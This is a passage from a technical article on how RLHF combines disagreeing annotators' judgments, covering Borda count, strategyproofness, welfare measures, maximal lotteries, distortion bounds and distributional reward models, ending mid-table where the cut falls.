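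If everyone prefers one response to another, Borda count always ranks the preferred response higher. A real reward model can fail to do this because it calculates all its scores from the same limited set of parameters, so a change that corrects one comparison can make another wrong.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, first proved this for linear reward models, which describe each response by a list of numerical features and score it by a weighted sum. The simplest illustration comes from Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, and needs only one annotator. Suppose the two features are length and accuracy, and the annotator cares ten times as much about accuracy:

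| Response | Length | Accuracy | Value to the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrected | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

The only annotator prefers the corrected response to the plain one. But two of the three comparisons involve the long response, which differs from the others almost entirely in length. If the size of the model's weights is limited, the best fit puts nearly all of the weight on length, because that reduces the loss most. The corrected response is slightly shorter than the plain one, so the model gives it a lower score.

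In this example, Hollender and Kraiczy impose the limit on the weights, but disagreement among annotators has much the same effect. A large gap between two disputed responses fits one side's choices better but the other side's much worse, so the weights stay small.

A bigger model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with suitably bounded weights and one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more. These proofs show that bad cases exist, not that large reward models often fail this way, and the polynomial proof builds its set of responses to suit the chosen degree. Using majority labels doesn't solve the problem either. Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule that uses only which side has the majority must sometimes contradict a unanimous preference.

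Changing the data is more promising. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under some further assumptions, a linear model respects unanimous preferences if the differences between compared responses are all the same size and point equally often in every direction. Real comparisons are nothing like this, but developers could get closer by choosing or reweighting pairs. Even in the ideal case, the model can overrule majorities.

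Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured how often such failures happen with real judgments. They used data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. In each vote, five people ranked four AI-written statements. A linear Bradley-Terry model fitted to 500 of these votes reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences. The researchers' method, which penalises reversals directly, reduced these figures to 0.44% and 1.72%.

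Some of these reversals may be harmless. Five people will all agree by chance on one pair in 16 even if the wider public is evenly split, and Borda count overrules some majorities by design. The improvement may also be smaller on new responses, because the researchers counted reversals in the same rankings they used for fitting. Still, the model fails on 2.24% of the easiest kind of case, and developers do use this type of model.

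### How trained reward models score contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues studied what reward models learn from annotators who disagree. They trained several reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from a language model with 8 billion parameters, and tested them on 500 new response pairs from each dataset. They trained one model to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, which run from 1 to 5 and were merged across annotators. The table shows the average gap between the scores this model gave the two responses in a pair.

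| Annotators' judgments | Gap in predicted score |
|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 1.57 |
| Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses | 1.34 |
| All contested pairs | 1.22 |
| Most called it a tie | 0.86 |

The gap between the two responses' scores was 78% as large on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed, and 85% as large where they disagreed most strongly. A chatbot trained on these scores would get almost as much reward for taking one side of a dispute as for giving an answer that everyone preferred.

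Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern for Bradley-Terry models, even those trained on every annotator's label instead of a merged one. The models also favoured one response fairly strongly on ties. After training on merged HelpSteer2 labels, the Bradley-Terry model gave the higher-scoring response an average win probability of 75% on agreed pairs and 67% on ties. After training on all the individual labels, the figures were 72% and 63%.

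The researchers conclude that reward models fail to distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones, but this slightly overstates the result in the table. The measure is the size of the gap between the two responses' scores, regardless of which is higher, so any error in the scores makes the gap larger, and even ties have a gap of 0.86. The gap for contested pairs is halfway between the gaps for ties and agreed pairs, so the model does partly distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones.

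Part of the problem is that merging the labels makes a narrow majority look like agreement. It is less clear why training on every label doesn't fix this. Contested pairs often differ visibly in length or format. If most annotators in the dataset tend to prefer longer answers, a model may apply that preference to every pair with a large difference in length, including pairs that annotators disagree on.

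Pooling can also mix answers to different questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness, on those for harmlessness, and on both together. They then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Predicted the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
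|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model lost some accuracy on helpfulness and still preferred the harmful answer a quarter of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to Borda count, under which a harmful answer that complies with the request can win often enough on helpfulness to outweigh its losses on harm, even if no annotator favours harmful answers.

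### When misreporting pays

So far everyone in the example has answered honestly, and the 51% who like A best have ended up with B. They could make A win if they all falsely claimed to prefer C to B. B would then no longer beat C every time, and the Borda scores would be 0.51 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.49 for B.

This would be hard to arrange because at least 47 of every 51 people in the group would have to take part, and they would need to know roughly how everyone else was voting. It is also risky because C, nobody's favourite, finishes only 0.01 behind the winner.

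Switching to another voting rule can't remove the problem entirely. With two options, voting for the one you like less can never help you. With three, how you rank B and C can affect whether A wins, so you may gain by lying about it. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if at least three options can win, people may hold any ranking, and the rule leaves nothing to chance, then someone can sometimes gain by misreporting unless one fixed person always decides the result. A rule under which nobody can ever gain by misreporting is called strategyproof.

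Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied this theorem to RLHF in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They proved that with k annotators, any strategyproof method will in the worst case achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. This is because such a method must either follow one annotator, whose wishes may be worthless to the others, or restrict itself to two fixed options, which may be worthless to everyone.

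Existing methods have the opposite weakness, which is that an annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences. In one of the paper's examples, two annotators judge two responses on two features, which we can call accuracy and warmth. The first annotator values only accuracy and the second only warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both features, while response B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. If both annotators are honest, A has the higher total value, 1 against 0.75. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first annotator's real satisfaction then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

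### Means, medians and the cost of honesty

The first annotator gained by exaggerating because the method adds everyone's values together. Suppose five people rate how cautious a chatbot should be from 0 to 100, and their honest answers are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The mean is 50. If the person who wants 70 says 100 instead, the mean rises to 56, which is closer to what they want. The median is 50 in both cases. That person could shift the median only by giving an answer below 50, which would move it further from 70. So on a single scale, if everyone wants the result to be as close as possible to their own ideal, taking the median is strategyproof. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply here because this assumption rules out some rankings, such as preferring both extremes to the middle.

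Kleine Buening and colleagues built an RLHF method on this idea. It fits a separate reward model to each annotator's comparisons, estimates how uncertain each fit is, and takes the median weight for each feature across annotators. The uncertainty leaves a range of possible medians, so the method picks the chatbot behaviour with the highest worst-case reward over that range.

The result is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the fits can shift the medians and leave a small incentive to lie. This incentive shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per annotator, provided those comparisons cover the full range of possible behaviour. If everyone is honest, the method's shortfall from the best possible average satisfaction is at most of the order of

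$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where d is the number of features, k the number of annotators and n the number of comparisons from each, leaving out logarithmic terms and a factor for how well the data cover the best behaviour. More annotators reduce the first term but increase the second. To stop the second from growing when the number of annotators doubles, each of them has to make four times as many comparisons, so the total amount of work rises eightfold.

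The method also requires a record of who made each choice, and it assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features. The chatbot must be able to combine any level of one feature with any level of another, such as full accuracy with any amount of warmth. The method relies on such combinations to avoid the 1/k limit, but real responses often involve trade-offs between features.

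The first term in the formula is the gap between the median and the mean, which may not shrink as more people take part if opinions are lopsided. If 80% of people give a feature no weight and 20% give it a weight of 10, the median is 0 and the mean is 2. In the earlier example of advice on college admissions, a median would ignore the low-income students who need to hear about the Pell Grant. The median keeps a minority from gaining influence by exaggerating how much it cares, but also from gaining influence by honestly caring more.

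Other researchers have designed payments that make honesty the most profitable choice for annotators. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider these often impractical.

Siththaranjan and colleagues and Kleine Buening and colleagues show that annotators can gain by misreporting their judgments, but their cases are hypothetical, and neither paper presents evidence that real annotators do this. An ordinary crowdworker has little reason to try, since they contribute a tiny share of the data and usually don't know what the others chose or how the developer will combine the answers. The risk seems greater when a small panel of interested parties sets a policy, or when an organised group can submit many responses through a public feedback button. A retest wouldn't expose deliberate misreporting, because people can give the same false answer twice, and the developer would count it as persistent disagreement.

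## Choosing a rule for combining judgments

A developer who doesn't want to use Borda count by default has to decide what the combined result is for. If annotators disagree because some of them are wrong about a question with a right answer, the aim is to find that answer. If they disagree because they want different things, there is no right answer, and the developer has to decide how much weight to give each person's wishes.

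### When there is a right answer

Suppose five annotators judge which of two responses solves a mathematical problem. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them are wrong at once, which makes it right 84% of the time:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{5-k} = 0.837$$

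If annotators judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of 11 is right 92% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 is right 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result, known as the jury theorem, in 1785. If each annotator is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of five is right 32% of the time, and adding annotators lowers that further.

A simple majority vote wastes information when some annotators are more accurate than others. If their errors are independent, the best weight for an annotator who is right with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). An annotator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% annotator outweighs five 60% annotators who all vote the other way.

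Developers rarely know these accuracies. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, working on errors in medical records, showed how to estimate them without an answer key. Their method starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote. It estimates how often each annotator gives each label when the provisional answer is A and when it is B, uses those rates to weight the votes, and recalculates the answers. It repeats these steps until the answers stop changing. The method can even use labels from an annotator who reliably confuses two labels, because it estimates each kind of mistake separately. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, note that methods for combining crowdworkers' labels generally assume each item has one true label, which annotators report with some error.

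### When annotators share a mistake

Majority voting and reliability weighting both fail if annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose one item in five misleads every annotator, for example because a confident response names the wrong algorithm. On the other items, each annotator is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each person is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is right only 79% of the time, instead of the 84% it would reach if all their errors were independent. Adding more annotators can't raise that above 80%.

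Reliability weighting can make things worse because it in effect scores annotators by how often they match the consensus. For example, one expert who is always right might join a large pool of annotators who all give the same wrong answer on 20% of the items, the traps. The ordinary annotators match the consensus on every trap and on 87.5% of the other items, so their estimated accuracy is 90%. The expert departs from the consensus on every trap, and so has an estimated accuracy of only 80% and gets the lowest weight.

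People who share a mistake agree with each other, so collecting more votes won't reveal it. The developer needs some items whose answers someone has checked independently, and these must include items likely to cause the same kind of mistake.

Reliability weighting also does harm when the disagreement is about values, because it treats anyone who often departs from the majority as inaccurate. *Hidden Consensus* cites research showing that plain majority voting on labels can already under-represent some social groups. A method that learned to discount those groups' members would under-represent them further. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends accounting for how inconsistent annotators are with themselves when combining harm ratings, but the annotators it classed as consistent were also stricter. Giving them more weight would make the system stricter about harm, whether or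 not it reduced the noise.

### Average, product and worst-off group

Suppose instead that annotators have made no mistakes but want different things. Let u_i(y) be how good response y is for person i, and assume for now that the developer can measure it. The table shows three responses and a population split into two equal halves. The product is one person's score from the first half times one person's score from the second.

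| Response | First half | Second half | Average | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Split | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Lopsided | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Halpern and colleagues use the first two responses to show that a developer has to choose an aim. Even and Split have the same average, but Even has the higher product. Lopsided has the highest average and product, but Even is better for whoever does worst. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) makes the choice explicit by treating maximising the average, resisting manipulation and limiting harm as different goals over the same set of possible impacts on people.

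A rule can count only the people whose preferences the developer has collected. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that the people with a stake in a system are typically not the ones who labelled its data. They think some groups may deserve more weight than others at particular stages of development, and suggest that a deliberative council with expert advisers could set the weights.

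**Average utility** is the most familiar aim:

$$W(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(y)$$

Choosing the response with the highest average value to users counts everyone equally and takes account of how much each person cares. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that a rational person with an equal chance of being anyone in society would choose the option with the highest average. If 80% of a college admissions chatbot's users would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant and 20% badly need to, the average can favour the 20%, while a vote would favour the 80%. But the average can also favour a response that gives some people nothing. A response worth 10 to half the population and nothing to the other half averages 5, so it beats one worth 4 to everybody.

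**The product of utilities**, which economists call Nash welfare, makes such sacrifices harder:

$$N(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} u_i(y)$$

When a rule multiplies people's scores, raising one person from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising another from 4 to 8, so a gain of a given size counts for more when the person's score is low. People's scores also don't need to share a unit, because multiplying all of one person's scores by ten makes every product ten times as large and leaves the ranking the same.

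The product needs a meaningful zero, however. A response worth 4 to half the people and 1 to the other half ties with Even, since both products are 4. If all the scores rise by 1, the products become 10 and 9, and the tie disappears. Comparisons show only the gaps between responses, so a developer can't use them to locate zero. Its position matters a great deal because one person's score of zero makes the whole product zero, even if everyone else loves the response.

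**The welfare of the worst-off group** is the aim of MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024. If π is the trained model's way of answering and g is a group of people, the goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{i \in g}\left[u_i(\pi)\right]$$

The argument for this rule is that people have a stronger complaint if they get almost nothing from a system they have to share than if they get a little less than they might. Taken literally, though, the rule lets a tiny gain for one group outweigh any loss to the rest. It would be an improvement under the rule if a group of 1% rose from 0.20 to 0.21 while the other 99% fell from 0.9 to 0.3.

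The result also depends on who defines the groups. A badly served minority inside a well-served group doesn't affect the result. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that such methods generally need to know which group each annotator belongs to, and many datasets don't record that.

### Lotteries over responses

A chatbot answers similar prompts many times, so it doesn't have to settle on one response. It can give different responses with different probabilities, which helps when majorities contradict each other. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, three people rank three colours:

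| | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Red | Green | Blue |
| Second | Blue | Red | Green |
| Third | Green | Blue | Red |

Two of the three people prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever colour is chosen, a majority would prefer another. Borda count gives a three-way tie, and chance in training would then decide which colour the chatbot favours.

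A maximal lottery is a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average. Write M(y, y′) for the share of people who prefer y to y′ minus the share who prefer y′ to y. A mixture p is a maximal lottery if, for every other mixture q,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p,\; y' \sim q}\left[M(y, y')\right] \ge 0$$

For Ana, Bob and Carla, the maximal lottery gives each colour a probability of one third. If one response beats every rival by a majority, that response gets all the probability. In the election where Borda count chose B over A, the maximal lottery would always choose A, even if exact copies of B or C were added. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can still change a maximal lottery.

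Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers introduced in 2023, trains a language model towards this kind of mixture. In place of a reward model that scores single responses, it uses a preference model that takes two responses and predicts how likely people are to choose each. The language model in effect plays against versions of itself. Both sides write a response, the preference model compares them, and training shifts the language model towards responses that win. The target is the policy with the best worst-case result against any opponent:

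$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The method's main attraction is that it never forces contradictory majorities into a single ranking, but the mixtures it produces can be strange. Suppose 40% of people share Ana's ranking, 35% share Bob's and 25% share Carla's. The table compares three rules, assuming that training under Borda count makes the model always choose the top-scoring colour.

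| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who rank it first | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Borda count | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Maximal lottery | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Proportional rule | 40% | 35% | 25% |

The maximal lottery gives green half the probability, although only 35% of people rank it first. Blue loses heavily to red, so any mixture that includes blue needs a lot of green, which beats red, to compensate.

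A colour can even lose probability by gaining support. Suppose that some people in Ana's group, making up 5 of its 40 percentage points, had at first ranked blue above red, with green still last. Red's probability would then have been 33%. When those people switch to ranking red above blue, red's probability falls to 30%. Kim and colleagues list this as a known failing of maximal lotteries.

They object more strongly to how RLHF and Nash learning handle a near tie between two responses. If slightly more than half of people prefer A, both methods would always give A, apart from the effect of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If a few people changed their minds, both would always give B.

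Kim and colleagues propose that a response's probability should instead follow the share of people who rank it first. Comparisons of pairs don't fully reveal these shares, but they do set a limit. The people who rank a response first must all prefer it to its strongest rival, so their share can't exceed

$$u(y) = \min_{y' \ne y} P(y \succ y')$$

The proportional rule divides each response's limit by the sum of the limits. This gives exactly the right shares in the table above, but it can be wrong in other cases. If half of people rank A, B, C and the other half rank C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, and the rule gives each response a third, even though nobody ranks B first. The pairwise results would be the same if all six possible rankings were equally common, and then a third of people would rank B first. No rule that uses only the pairwise results can therefore give the right shares in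 both cases.

Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Each film's probability of being picked was at least 49% of its share of first choices, whereas RLHF and Nash learning never picked some films that people ranked first. But the rule's picks beat a randomly chosen film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for Nash learning. The benefit was less clear when they trained a small language model on GPT-4.1's comparisons. In a test with groups that preferred different styles, the worst-represented group got 50% of its proportional share, compared with 38% under direct preference optimisation. In a similar test on expertise, the figure hardly changed.

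A more basic problem with the proportional rule is that it doesn't match responses to the people who want them. If 80% of users want a blunt answer and 20% want a gentle one, always being blunt satisfies 80%, while a proportional mixture satisfies 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. The rule also works badly for refusals. If 10% of annotators think a chatbot should help with a dangerous request, a proportional chatbot would help one time in ten, and a user who asked ten times would have a 65% chance of getting help at least once.

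### What win rates leave out

Ordinary comparisons don't reveal average utility, which may seem the natural aim for a developer who rejects lotteries. Suppose three people compare A with B. A's utility is 4 higher than B's for one person and 1.05 lower for each of the others. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they choose A with probabilities of 98%, 26% and 26%, which average 50%. Three people who see no difference would also choose A 50% of the time. Yet the average gap in utility is 0.63 in the first group and 0 in the second.

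This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. Someone's chance of choosing A can't go above 100% however much they care, so the person with a gap of 4 adds only 48 percentage points to an even chance. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because both groups would keep producing the same votes. Halpern and colleagues note that the problem arises for any nonlinear link between utility and choice.

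Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average utility this can cost. They define the distortion of a rule as

$$\frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility the rule achieves}}$$

in the worst case over all possible populations. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number η describes how reliably people choose the response they value more. With unlimited data but only one comparison per person, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

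$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}$$

when there are many possible responses. Nash learning achieves this limit exactly. For Borda count, Gölz and colleagues prove only that the distortion is at most the square of this number. The table turns these results into the share of the best possible average that each rule is sure to reach.

| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning reaches at least | Borda count reaches at least |
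|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 92% | 85% |
| 4 | 98% | 48% | 23% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20% | 4% |

Borda count's true guarantee may be better than the one in the last column, but it is always worse than Nash learning's, and for large η it is at most about half as good. The guarantees get weaker as people's choices become more reliable, because if people always pick the response they prefer, however slightly, their choices contain no information about how much they prefer it.

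An example with an intense minority shows why no rule can do better. Suppose that 17% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the other 83% value the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. With η at 4, every pair of responses splits almost exactly 50–50. The special response has an average utility of 0.17, about twice the 0.083 of the others, but a rule could choose it only by luck because the votes don't distinguish it from them.

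Nash learning has the best possible guarantee because its mixture of responses wins at least half the time against every other mixture, including the one with the highest average utility. A mixture that loses to it at least half the time can't have a higher average utility by more than a certain factor. A Borda winner does well only on average against the whole pool of responses, so proving its guarantee requires comparing both the winner and the best response with the pool, which uses the same approximation twice.

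The penalty for drifting from the starting model can make RLHF much worse, with distortion growing exponentially in η, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee. In the bad case, most comparisons involve a response that the starting model almost never writes. The reward model fits those comparisons at the expense of the two responses the chatbot will choose between, and scores the worse one higher. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether this can happen when developers draw the comparisons from the starting model's own responses.

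They also apply their results to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' choices. In the worst case, the top-ranked model could be far less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

Real populations may be much less troublesome than these worst cases. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used a tasting survey in which 3,369 people had rated four coffees. They derived one comparison from each person's ratings, with no random error, so η was infinite and the theory gave no guarantee. Even so, the worst-served of six overlapping groups would have been only 28% better off with its own best mixture than with the one from Nash learning. All the mixtures had to stay fairly close to an even one, which limited how badly any group could do.

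In the same test, Nash learning raised welfare in the population as a whole but lowered it for several groups. If everyone had received an even mixture of the four coffees, the worst-served group would have been only 12% better off switching to its favorite. The figure fell to 8% when the mixture depended on which groups a person belonged to.

### What richer feedback can recover

Asking each person for two comparisons instead of one reveals the intense minority. Suppose everyone compares the special response with two different ordinary ones. If people were indifferent, 25% would choose the special response both times. In the population above, about 30% would, because someone who chooses it once is about twice as likely as a random person to belong to the minority that loves it. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how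 many people are of each type. A developer could then maximize the average, the product or any other measure of welfare.

However, the rule has to take into account which two answers came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues prove that Borda count and Nash learning face the same limit no matter how many comparisons each person makes, because both use only the totals for each pair.

Letting people pick the best of three responses also helps. If half of people rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. But nobody in the first case would pick B as the best of the three, while a third of people in the second would. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that, under suitable conditions, best-of-three choices reveal essentially everything about how preferences vary.

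Graded ratings contain more information than yes-or-no answers. Kagrecha and colleagues give the example of two policies, on abortion and on traffic, that both have 60% approval, although opinions on abortion cluster at the extremes. They asked 39 Thai crowdworkers 1,020 questions about social attitudes, then used some workers' ratings to predict the distribution of the others' ratings. With a five-point scale, a trained model needed about 44% fewer people than simple averaging to be equally accurate, but it had almost no advantage with yes-or-no answers. Averaging ignores some of the detail in graded ratings. For example, when it estimates how many people would give a rating of 2 or less, it doesn't use whether the rest said 3 or 5.

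Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, propose measuring how long annotators take to choose, which requires no extra work from them. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person comparing A with B gradually accumulates noisy evidence that drifts towards A at a speed v equal to the gap in utility. The person chooses A when the total reaches a threshold b, or B when it reaches −b. Without the times, this is the Bradley-Terry model with a score gap of 2bv. The times add information because someone with a large utility gap tends to reach a threshold quickly.

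Their estimate of the average gap is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,w_b(t_i)$$

where z is +1 for A and −1 for B, t is the time taken, and w is a weight that is large for fast choices and close to zero for slow ones. For very fast choices the weight is roughly b/t, so halving the time doubles it. The weights make each person's expected contribution exactly equal to their utility gap. In the example with gaps of 4, −1.05 and −1.05, the average would come out at 0.63, as it should. Echenique and colleagues estimate b from how rare extremely fast choices are, which depends mostly on how far the evidence has to travel. If the model is right, the distortion falls to 1 as the data grow, even with a single choice from each anonymous person.

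The researchers tested the method on 13,793 choices in which 98 people picked between a smaller sum today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. They first fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person and averaged the results. They then tried to recover the direction of this average, meaning the relative importance of money and delay, from anonymous samples. With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity to the target was about 0.998 with response times (an error of about 4 degrees) and 0.993 to 0.994 without them (about 6.5 degrees). Response times improved the estimate, but choices alone were already close, and the task had only two features.

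AI responses would be a much harder test. An annotator comparing two long responses spends most of the time reading, and people read at different speeds. The method also assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so a cautious annotator with strong preferences would look like one who hardly cares. A careless annotator who clicks after two seconds would get more weight than anyone else. Echenique and colleagues suggest adjustments for reading time and differences in caution, but standard preference datasets don't yet record response times, so nobody can test the adjustments on those datasets.

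### Whether intensities can be compared at all

Some economists would reject the search for average utility. Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could show that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. If Ann always chooses what she prefers, multiplying all of her utilities by ten changes none of her choices, so her choices can't show which scale is correct. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't solve this problem. In that model, a gap of 1 always means a 73% chance of choosing the higher-scored option, so the unit measures how consistently someone chooses. A careful annotator with mild preferences can be just as consistent as a careless one with strong preferences.

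The developer could choose a common scale by setting each person's least favourite response at 0 and their favourite at 1. This gives everyone similar influence, which is a reasonable principle, but it doesn't measure how much anyone cares. For example, someone choosing between two fonts gets the same range as someone whose health is at stake.

Echenique and colleagues reply that intensity can be measured. They start from Arrow's theorem, which shows that when there are three or more options, no rule based only on people's rankings can satisfy a short list of basic conditions of fairness and efficiency. They cite 1977 work by the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, who traced this result to the assumption that utilities can't be compared between people. If utilities can be compared to some degree, they can be added, and Echenique and colleagues think response times can make that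 comparison possible. But their method compares people only by assuming that everyone has the same threshold, which Robbins would have questioned. If Ann needs twice as much evidence as Ben before she chooses, her slower answers don't show whether she cares less.

Amartya Sen gave a more modest reply, arguing that rough comparisons are often enough. We can conclude without an exact scale that Nero's pleasure at the burning of Rome was smaller than the suffering of all the other Romans. The Pell Grant case is similar. A low-income student who never hears of the grant may lose thousands of dollars, while a richer student who has to skip a paragraph loses a few seconds. Averaging favors mentioning the grant on any plausible scale. Rough comparisons are much less useful when half of users want blunt answers and half want gentle ones.

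A developer can also avoid measuring how strongly people feel by choosing a rule that doesn't compare intensities, such as a maximal lottery or the proportional rule. But a maximal lottery gives a mild preference and an urgent need the same weight, so if 80% of users voted against information about the grant, it would never be shown. In cases like this, it may be better to count something both sides can observe, such as how many eligible students apply for the grant, than to try to measure intensity.

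## Keeping the disagreement instead of settling it

Voting rules and welfare measures produce one answer, or one mixture of answers, for everyone. A developer can also leave the disagreement unresolved. The reward model can record how divided people are about a response, the system can learn what each user or group wants, or the answer can present several views. Each approach suits some causes of disagreement and can do harm when applied to others.

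### Predicting a range of scores

An ordinary reward model gives each response one number. In distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, the model gives each response a range of scores, meant to show how its value varies with the hidden context. In the simpler version, the range is a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the chance that someone prefers A to B is

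$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts a distance along the normal curve into a probability. This is Thurstone's law without the correlation term. The method needs no new kind of data, because training simply adjusts μ and σ until the formula fits the recorded choices. A response gets a large σ if it sometimes loses to poor responses and sometimes beats excellent ones. A second version replaces the curve with a separate probability for each of several fixed scores, so it can represent two camps with nobody in between.

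This is mainly useful when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Suppose a harmful answer to a jailbreak has a mean score of 1 and a σ of 1, because it does well on helpfulness and badly on harm, while a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a σ of 0.3. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but a risk-averse developer compares a low point on each curve instead. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the score that only 1% of the curve falls below, which is μ − 2.33σ. That is −1.33 for the harmful answer and −0.20 for the refusal, so the developer would choose the refusal.

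They tested this on Anthropic's combined comparisons:

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Predicted the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal curve, comparing means | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal curve, comparing low points | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, comparing means | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, comparing low points | 13.4% | 66.2% |

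The improvement comes entirely from risk aversion, because the distributional models did worse than the ordinary one when the researchers compared means. Combining separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness would probably work even better, since the model trained only on harmlessness rarely scored the harmful answer higher. Distributional learning is for datasets where nobody recorded which question each annotator answered.

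Keeping the disagreement can also show that something is missing from a dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between responses rather than from the spread of scores for each response. With the normal curve, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and only 0.53 for the two together. The second version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, so the shares can be compared only within one version.

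A large σ doesn't show why people's choices varied. Anonymous votes on a pair can't separate lasting disagreement from random error, and neither can the distributional model, which estimates σ by assuming a shape for the curve and pooling many pairs. A long technical response that everyone reads in a hurry could get as large a σ as one that people consistently disagree about, and risk aversion would penalise both.

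Risk aversion also works badly for differences in taste. Suppose half of users value a blunt answer at 1 and half at −1, while everyone values a vague answer at −0.5. Comparing the answers by their lowest values favors the vague one, even though its average is −0.5 and the blunt answer's is 0. In effect, whoever dislikes a response most can veto it. This is reasonable for dangerous requests, where wrongly helping does far more harm than wrongly refusing, but not for tone.

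### Detecting contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues improved the method by training on every annotator's label, including ties, and by distinguishing slight preferences from significant ones. Their model predicts a curve for the difference between the two scores. The part of the curve between −0.5 and 0.5 represents a tie, the parts between 0.5 and 1.5 on either side of zero represent slight preferences, and the parts beyond 1.5 on either side represent significant ones. Training matches the area of each part to the share of annotators who gave that label. If two annotators significantly prefer A and two significantly prefer B, only a wide curve will fit.

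HelpSteer2 trained a model to predict the share of annotators who would give a response each score from 1 to 5. The model treats a response as divisive if both 1s and 5s are likely.

The table shows how well each model picked out contested pairs, those with strong preferences on both sides. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that the model ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random uncontested one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

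| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
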